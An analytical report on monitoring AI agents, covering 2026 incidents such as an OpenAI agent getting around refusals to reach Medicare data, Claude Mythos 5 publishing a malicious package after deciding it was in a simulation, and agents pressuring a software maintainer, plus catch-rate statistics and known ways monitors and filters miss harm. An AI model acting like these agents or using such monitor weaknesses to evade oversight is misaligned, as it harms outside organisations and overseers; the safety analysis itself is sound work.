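The table can't show how long a typical harmful action goes unnoticed, because it leaves out every case that nobody has discovered.

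The exposure at Meta lasted two hours, which was short by comparison, but exposing data can cause harm quickly. Every hour gives more people the chance to see the data, and anyone who copies it in the first minute can keep it. The length of the exposure is therefore a poor measure of the total loss.

OpenAI's 30 minutes starts when the session ends, so if an agent does something harmful one hour into a 20-hour session, the review could come more than 19 hours later. Checks at fixed intervals during the session avoid this delay. OpenAI now plans to run one every 30 minutes for its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents. At that interval, the next check comes 15 minutes after a harmful action on average, plus however long the monitor takes to read.

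### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it gained access to Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

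The defence minister said the portal held totals on healthcare use across the country, not individual medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

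OpenAI found the incident in a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the parliamentary documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

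From the access to the agency's confirmation, the delay was about 89 days:

- 54 days until OpenAI discovered the access
- 30 days until it told the agency
- 5 days until the agency confirmed the weakness

Even if OpenAI had noticed immediately, the last two delays would still have left the agency unaware for five weeks. The agent's access had presumably ended long before then, but other people could have used the same weakness until somebody fixed it. T in the model should therefore run until the person who can stop the harm knows enough to act, which in this case was well after the discovery.

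OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even with only partial information. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and will add monitoring during training.

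A monitor running alongside the agent might have prevented the access, because a check after one action can still come before a more damaging one. The agent had already failed to get non-public data elsewhere, and Albanese said that the portal had also refused it before it found a way around. Repeated attempts after refusals are a warning sign in a task about public spending. If a monitor had quickly flagged the earlier attempt and stopped the run, the agent would never have reached Medicare's files. Similarly, in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in.

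### Anthropic's breaches and the blocking classifier

The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, four runs affected the same organisation, and Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

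Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the organisations three days after identifying the breaches, compared with 30 days for OpenAI. The damage had been done well before then, so earlier notice could not have changed much.

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the repository's own security systems removed it. If the 15 affected systems downloaded it at a steady rate, a response within 15 minutes would still have come too late for about four of them. Protecting all 15 would have required a check that blocked the upload.

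Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner. At the time, the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations live and mostly reviewed samples afterwards. The models also ran without the safeguards on its public models. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it had removed them because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

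By 31 August, Anthropic had built a classifier for its evaluations that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it:

1. blocks the action before it runs
2. ends the task
3. alerts a person

Ending the task matters because an agent that meets a single refusal may try something else, as the agent on the Medicare portal did. The person who gets the alert also doesn't have to rush to stop a running agent. But a false alarm throws away the whole run, and some of these exercises involve more than a day of work.

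Unexpected internet access is also a good thing for the classifier to look for, because it can be detected from the network without relying on the agent's view of where it is. Mythos 5 recognised early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's offline monitors accepted that view.

Anthropic added a similar classifier to higher-risk training environments after pausing them for several weeks. At the end of August, some still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. Outside organisations also test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and the company asked them to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. If a run goes beyond the agreed scope, the monitor has to alert a person and end the exercise.

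Even with these changes, reviewing actions afterwards is still necessary, because a blocking classifier stops the behaviour its designers expected, and later reviews help them learn what else to expect. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found various faults in its sandboxes that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

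### Live monitoring of hacking tests

AISI had its own incident in the same weeks. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

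The activity began on 25 July, but the alert came only on the morning of 28 July. Staff then started reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, so the loss seems to have been small despite the three-day delay, but it acknowledges that in several cases avoiding harm depended on attentive people rather than on any technical barrier. The delay also gave later agents time to find and reuse accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

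AISI attributes the late discovery to its use of general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.

Building such a monitor is harder for hacking tests than for most work. If an agent doing ordinary coding work attacks another computer, the attack is itself a warning sign. In a hacking test, the agent is supposed to attack the practice target but must not use the same attack on anyone else. A monitor that checks only the type of action will either stop the test constantly or let every attack through.

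The monitor therefore needs to know which targets are permitted, which is why Anthropic asks its partners to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. A list of network addresses is safer than a list of names, because an invented target can have the same name as a real website, as happened in one of Anthropic's breaches. A simple rule can then block any connection to an address that isn't on the list, without judging the agent's intentions.

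The rule works less well when agents need the open internet. If a test allows agents to download tools from a public code platform, the platform's address has to be on the list, but an agent can then also use the platform to contact other people on it. The monitor would have to separate reading from writing, for example by allowing downloads and blocking posts. Anthropic decides such cases individually with its evaluators, based on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

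In tests, unlike ordinary work, nobody is waiting for the result. Evaluators can therefore set a low threshold for stopping a run and accept many false alarms, since a wrongly stopped run usually requires only the computing needed to repeat it. They do have to record which runs they stopped, because the most persistent attempts are the most likely to trigger the monitor, and counting those as failures would make the model appear less capable than it is.

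## Measuring how much harm the system misses

The table of incidents gives delays only for cases that somebody eventually discovered. A company also needs to know how many cases nobody discovers. It can't learn this from a lack of alarms, because a monitor would raise none if the agents behaved well or if it missed everything they did wrong.

For example, a company might think there is a 50% chance that last month's runs included one act of sabotage. If its monitoring system finds nothing, the company should lower that estimate, but by how much depends on c, the share of such acts that the system catches. Ignoring false alarms, the remaining chance is (1 − c) ÷ (2 − c):

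- 5% if the system catches 95% of sabotage
- 31% if it catches 55%
- 49% if it catches 5%

A quiet month is therefore reassuring only if the company already has good evidence that its system catches most sabotage.

### The catch rate of the whole system

A monitor's own catch rate covers only one stage. Before anybody can respond to a harmful action, its record has to reach a monitor, the monitor has to flag it, any later filters have to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to recognise the harm. The catch rate of the whole system is the product of these stages:

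whole-system catch rate = coverage × flagging × survival of later filters × recognition by reviewers

With invented rates, 1,000 harmful actions might go through the stages like this:

| Stage | Rate | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 900 |
| Flagging by the monitor | 85% | 765 |
| Survival of later filters | 80% | 612 |
| Recognition by reviewers | 90% | 551 |

The system catches 55% of the harm, although no stage misses more than a fifth of what reaches it. If the company published only its monitor's 85% catch rate, outsiders would greatly overestimate how much harm the system catches. Each stage's rate also has to be measured on cases that the previous stage passed on, because reviewers who recognise 90% of blatant cases may do worse on the cases a good monitor flags.

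The sampling rate applies after coverage and before flagging. If the monitor reads a random 25% of trajectories, the system catches 25% × 55%, or about 14%, of harmful trajectories. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it catches about one in 900.

Sampling single steps lowers the whole-system rate by less than this when the monitor gets several chances to detect the same harm. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), one of the company's monitors read a random 25% of the steps in which its most common agent software took an action, along with each step's prompt, which usually contains the earlier history. If ten later steps each give the monitor a chance to see a harmful action, it sees the action at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. The whole-system rate then falls only from 55% to 52%.

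A system with a mediocre catch rate can still expose an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If an agent has five harmful runs and misses are independent, a 55% catch rate gives a 98% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic relies partly on this argument. It expects that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, because a model that decides separately at each opportunity can't easily arrange to attack exactly once. Even at the attack rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, there is about a 63% chance that the model would attack never or at least twice.

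This is correct, but in more than half of that 63% there is no attack. When the model does attack, it attacks exactly once 58% of the time. For a more cautious model that averages one attack in ten such periods, that figure rises to 95%. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that attacks often and fairly weak for one that attacks rarely. It also depends on misses being independent, since a monitor that can't recognise one kind of harm will miss all five runs.

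The formula also holds only if every stage is working. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's framework for assessing monitoring. The framework covers which agents a company monitors, whether agents can hide harm from the monitors, whether they can get flagged harm past people, and whether they can break the monitors. The first three correspond roughly to the stages in the table, but the fourth has no counterpart there. If a monitor is down for one month in twelve, the 55% falls to zero for that month and to about 50% for the year. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

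### Seeded tests

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which cases are harmful. For example, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used 120 sets of synthetic financial audit documents, some with deliberately inserted errors. The results for 100 inserted errors were statistically indistinguishable from those for clean documents, and nobody could have discovered this without knowing where the errors were.

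A seeded test of a whole monitoring system might go like this:

1. The testers choose the kinds of harm they want to measure, such as leaked data or unauthorised changes to code.
2. They write transcripts that contain this harm, or edit real ones, and somebody else confirms that the harm is really there.
3. They add the transcripts to a normal day's traffic at the point where agents' logs come in, without any label that a monitor or reviewer could see.
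4. They record the last stage that each transcript reached.
5. They tell the reviewers afterwards, so that nobody responds to an invented incident, and remove the transcripts from the company's statistics.

Suppose the testers seed 60 transcripts. The monitor receives 54 of them and flags 46, the later filters keep 37, and reviewers escalate 33. The whole-system catch rate is 33 ÷ 60, or 55%. The largest loss is the nine transcripts that the filters drop, so the company has reason to examine its filters before it buys a better monitor.

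The figure of 54 measures coverage only if the testers spread the transcripts realistically over the places where agents run, including custom set-ups. Most testers skip this step and give the transcripts directly to the monitor, so their tests measure only flagging.

Sixty transcripts also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval around 55% runs from about 42% to 68%. Even if the system caught all 60, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. If the 60 are split evenly among six kinds of harm, the system could catch all ten transcripts of one kind and still have a true miss rate of up to 26% for that kind. To reliably tell a monitor that catches 95% from one that catches 90%, a company would need around 430 transcripts per monitor, or fewer if both monitors read the same ones.

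These intervals account only for chance. A company can use them to estimate how the system would do on more transcripts of the same kind, but real harm may look different.

### When the agent is trying not to be caught

In an ordinary seeded test, an agent might delete the wrong file and make no effort to hide it. A control evaluation assumes that the agent wants to do harm and avoid being caught, so the people or models producing the test transcripts try to make the harm hard to notice. Catch rates are generally lower in these evaluations.

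How far they fall depends heavily on how the evaluators make the transcripts. Griffin and colleagues tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used, built on GPT-5.4 and similar to the one the company described in March. They kept the monitor and the 30 tasks the same and changed only how they produced the harmful transcripts. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, even though they had never used this monitor's verdicts to improve the transcripts. In a second test environment, it ranged from 0% to 16%.

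If they had used only their existing methods, they would have found a miss rate of at most 0.5% and might have concluded that the monitor was excellent. They report that their attempts to improve on these methods had little success for several weeks, and another team could easily have stopped then and published the lower figure.

The 23% figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Its 95% interval runs from 11% to 37%, and nobody knows whether a real agent would behave as in the transcripts used to estimate it. Griffin and colleagues point out that a developer can dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic if the test is very hard, while a low miss rate on an easier test doesn't show that the monitor would cope with something worse. They conclude that anyone who uses such a figure to vouch for a monitor should explain explicitly why the test transcripts are informative, and that nobody yet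 has a strong argument for this.

Their agent was also less capable than the monitor, whereas developers' agents are usually at least as capable as their monitors. The measured miss rates could therefore be too low for the agents that matter most.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Both companies test their monitors with "synthetic attacks", which are seeded transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. In a 2026 study of the two companies' reports on offline monitoring, GovAI concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published information how effective either system is overall.

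Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get through the rest of the system and reach a person. Later filters may discard some that the monitors correctly flagged. In the invented example, Anthropic's figure would correspond to the 85%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had separately flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

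The study recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. report the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the system sends to human review
3. report the fraction of those reviewed transcripts that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent

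Multiplying the first three figures would estimate the whole-system catch rate. The company in the example would report 90%, 68% (85% × 80%) and 90%, from which anyone could calculate the 55%. The fourth figure would help outsiders judge whether a catch comes in time to limit the damage. GovAI adds that the second and third figures are informative only if the fifth recommendation is met. Griffin and colleagues' results suggest that this will be the hardest recommendation to meet.

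A company that reports monitoring 90% of outputs should also describe what the other 10% contains, because harm may be concentrated there. It should also publish the number of transcripts behind each catch rate, since a rate of 100% could mean five catches out of five or 500 out of 500.

### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

IT Brief UK calls the comparison with employee reports one of the clearest claims in OpenAI's March disclosure. OpenAI also says the monitor found further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

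The claim could be true of a poor monitor. For example, 100 harmful runs might include 20 obvious ones and 80 subtle ones, with employees reporting only obvious ones. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious runs and 30% of the subtle ones would flag 44 in total. It would flag everything that employees reported, plus 24 subtle runs that they didn't, but miss the other 56.

The number of employee reports also matters, but OpenAI's announcement, as Tarre and IT Brief UK describe it, doesn't include that number. If there were ten reports and the system had caught every case, its miss rate could still be about 26%, even on the kind of case employees notice.

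If the monitor had missed several incidents that ordinary employees spotted, the comparison would have shown OpenAI that something was badly wrong. The comparison also has the advantage of using real incidents rather than constructed ones. But passing it is only weak evidence that a monitor is good.

Marcus Williams, who argued that the monitor should notice a model planning to evade it, also said that trying to break the monitor was now a high priority at OpenAI. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

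### Anthropic's detection figures

Anthropic has published more numbers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave these results for its Claude Opus 4.5 monitor:

| What the monitor read | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attack runs generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied by AISI | 37 | 100% |
| Attack runs supplied by other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
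| Real runs that people had edited to include harm | 5 | 5 of 5 |

The edited real runs are probably the most realistic, but catching five out of five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. The people who edited them didn't use a monitor's feedback to make the harm harder to detect. Anthropic described the whole exercise as an early pilot and hadn't tested the filter that came after the monitor. Each week, that filter handled around 10,000 flags, and a researcher read about 20 of the flagged transcripts along with summaries. The system's catch rate therefore depended heavily on a filter whose performance nobody had measured.

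By April, Anthropic had tested a newer monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, on a wider range of material:

| What the monitor read | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behaviour | Not stated | 100% |
| Runs that people made in an internal exercise | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal runs with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Runs in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a harmful side task | 69 | 93% |
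| A hard set of benchmark transcripts | 20 | 87% |
| The same set, each after 200,000 tokens of harmless record | 20 | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Not stated | 1% |

The last row is roughly the false-alarm rate that accompanies the catch rates in the other rows, since nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless. The drop from 87% to 63% suggests that a catch rate measured on short transcripts may not apply to an agent that works for days. A separate monitor that read only the agent's own output, without the prompt, flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning passages.

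When a METR employee tried to get past the April monitor, its detection rate ranged from high to almost zero, depending on the strategy. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to find the most effective strategies unless somebody gave them the details. An average detection rate would be misleading because it would depend mostly on how many effective and ineffective strategies the tester happened to try.

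In a small test of the next stage, also reported in the April update, Anthropic added the five transcripts from its internal exercise to a day's real traffic, and the later filters surfaced four of them. GovAI asks for this kind of figure, but four out of five is consistent with a survival rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The filters remove 95% of the monitor's flags, so they could easily remove a real case. Anthropic regularly changes the filters without checking how many harmful cases the new version would lose, and it ran no similar test for the monitor that reads only the agent's output.

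In real traffic, the system also missed two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitor correctly flagged both, but the later filters didn't surface either one. Anthropic thinks this is because the filters focus on more dangerous behaviour. The system did surface several of the most important dangerous actions from the model's internal use, and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed.

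Anthropic's best guess is that its catch rate for individual transcripts is high against most kinds of harm from a coding agent, except strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. That guess is reasonable for the flagging stage, but nobody outside the company can calculate the catch rate for the whole system, because the published figures leave out how well reviewers recognise harm and what share of harmful actions the monitors cover.

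### Whether constructed transcripts resemble real misconduct

In the April results, the monitor flagged every synthetic run with dangerous behaviour but only five of the seven real runs. An earlier version had flagged 92% of the synthetic runs and six of the seven real ones. The results on real runs differ by only one transcript, which could easily be chance. But a company that looked only at the synthetic runs would have seen a clear improvement and would not have known that the monitor may be no better at catching real cases.

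Constructed transcripts can be too easy to flag because they contain traces of how they were made. Griffin and colleagues found that models instructed to do a "side task" often use that phrase in their reasoning. The evaluators remove the instruction before the monitor reads the transcript, so the agent appears to bring up a side task that nobody requested. Monitors often quote the phrase when they explain a flag. A real agent would have no reason to use it, and the monitor might miss the same harm without it.

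The traces can also make a transcript too hard. Sometimes the monitor concluded that the agent had either received an instruction the monitor couldn't see or imagined one, and treated the action as an honest mistake. It's unclear whether real agents would often lead a monitor to that conclusion.

A monitor can score well on every constructed test set and still miss most of a real incident, because real incidents can have features that no tester thought of. The best example so far is Claude Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitors on that incident, they flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% without it. No earlier evaluation had revealed this weakness, and *Griffin and colleagues* know of no published test that had produced this kind of reasoning.

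Anthropic's alignment researchers face a similar problem when a model misbehaves in a scenario they built. They ask whether such a situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. For a seeded transcript, the second question becomes whether the harm would leave the same evidence in a real run.

Companies can reduce the gap by starting from real trajectories and editing them as little as possible, or by replaying past incidents, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. Replays are the most realistic tests, but they include only harm that somebody has already discovered, and a company usually fixes its monitor with those incidents in mind. I think the best a company can do at present is report results separately for synthetic, edited and real transcripts. If the monitor does much worse on the real ones, the company should trust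 the other results less.

### Estimating the total from two searches

A company can also estimate how much harm it misses without constructing anything, by searching the same activity twice in different ways. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

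Suppose the monitor finds 40 harmful cases in a month. An independent audit of the same month finds 10, and 8 of these are among the monitor's 40. The monitor therefore found 8 of the audit's 10 cases, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all harmful cases, the total is:

40 ÷ 0.8 = 40 × 10 ÷ 8 = 50

The two searches together found 42 different cases (40 + 10 − 8), so about 8 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten audited cases. Eight out of ten is consistent with a catch rate from 44% to 97%, so the total could be anywhere from the 42 known cases to about 90.

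The method works only if being found by one search doesn't make a case more or less likely to be found by the other. If both searches miss the same kind of harm, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 50 more cases of subtle sabotage that neither search can recognise. The monitor would still find 40 cases and the audit 10, with 8 found by both, so the estimate would remain 50 when the true total was 100. If the monitor could find 10% of the subtle cases and the audit 2%, the estimate would rise only to about 61.

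OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is an extreme example. If the monitor flagged every case that employees reported, the formula gives a total equal to the number the monitor found, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. That total would almost certainly be too low, because obvious cases are easier for both employees and monitors to find.

A random audit would avoid much of this problem because it doesn't favour obvious cases, provided that the auditors recognise harm when they read it. But to find 10 of 50 harmful cases this way, they would have to read a fifth of all trajectories, or 2 million out of 10 million. In practice, the second search will usually rely on complaints, security alerts or another AI monitor, each of which tends to find some of the same cases as the first search.

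The formula's result can look reassuring, as it does for Anthropic's two searches for breaches in its cybersecurity tests. The first search found three incidents and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, missed a fourth. The wider search found all four. The formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, so none would seem to remain undetected.

However, the fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the first search didn't cover, so that search could not have found it. Both searches also looked for the same kind of problem, a model that had reached the internet. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it reported that the second search had identified them again. The result provides good evidence that few similar breaches remain in those transcripts, but it provides almost none about other kinds of harm. In its follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether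 Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it disclosed in July were the only ones. A company can honestly answer such a question only for the kinds of incident it has searched for.

### How much to publish about monitoring

Outsiders need details about a monitoring system to judge it, but a misaligned model might be able to use the same details to evade it, because models learn from public text and many can search the web.

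Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards rely significantly on obscurity, and it left specific weaknesses out of the public April update and, later, the August Risk Report. As a check, it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, and none mentioned the omitted ones. ai.rud.is considers the omission from the August report reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

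When OpenAI published the share of coding traffic it monitors, a reader worried that such figures could eventually help a model evade monitoring, but acknowledged that a capable model might assume that somebody monitors everything. Williams replied that other developers seemed to be doing worse on monitoring, and that trying to make it normal across the industry was more important.

The two sides are easier to reconcile once they separate rates from specific weaknesses. A 55% catch rate on seeded transcripts indicates that a misaligned model might be caught, but not how it could avoid detection, whereas a description of an unmonitored tool would reveal exactly where it could act. Most of what GovAI recommends consists of rates, which help outsiders a great deal but would help a misaligned model little. Coverage by type of deployment is the hardest case, because a low number reveals where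 the gaps are. A company could publish the overall figure and show the breakdown only to outside reviewers until it has closed the largest gaps.

Secrecy also protects a company less well against its own agents than against outsiders. Anthropic made the hidden passages available to its technical employees in general, many of whom work with agents all day. The company itself considers cases where details of the weaknesses might appear in a model's prompt. A hidden weakness is safest if the company fixes it soon, but hiding it removes some of the outside pressure to fix it.

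In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, so that a system can be checked without publishing everything about it. The evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether people handle the flags properly. The whole-system catch rate depends mainly on these three stages.

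METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. One flaw made the system misclassify some of the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Published rates would not have revealed it, because seeded transcripts sent directly to the monitor bypass the faulty part.

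Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators, who depend on the company for access. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affects their conclusions. Serious problems that the company leaves unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But the early assessments were small, and these voluntary commitments don't guarantee that evaluators can measure the whole system and publish the result.
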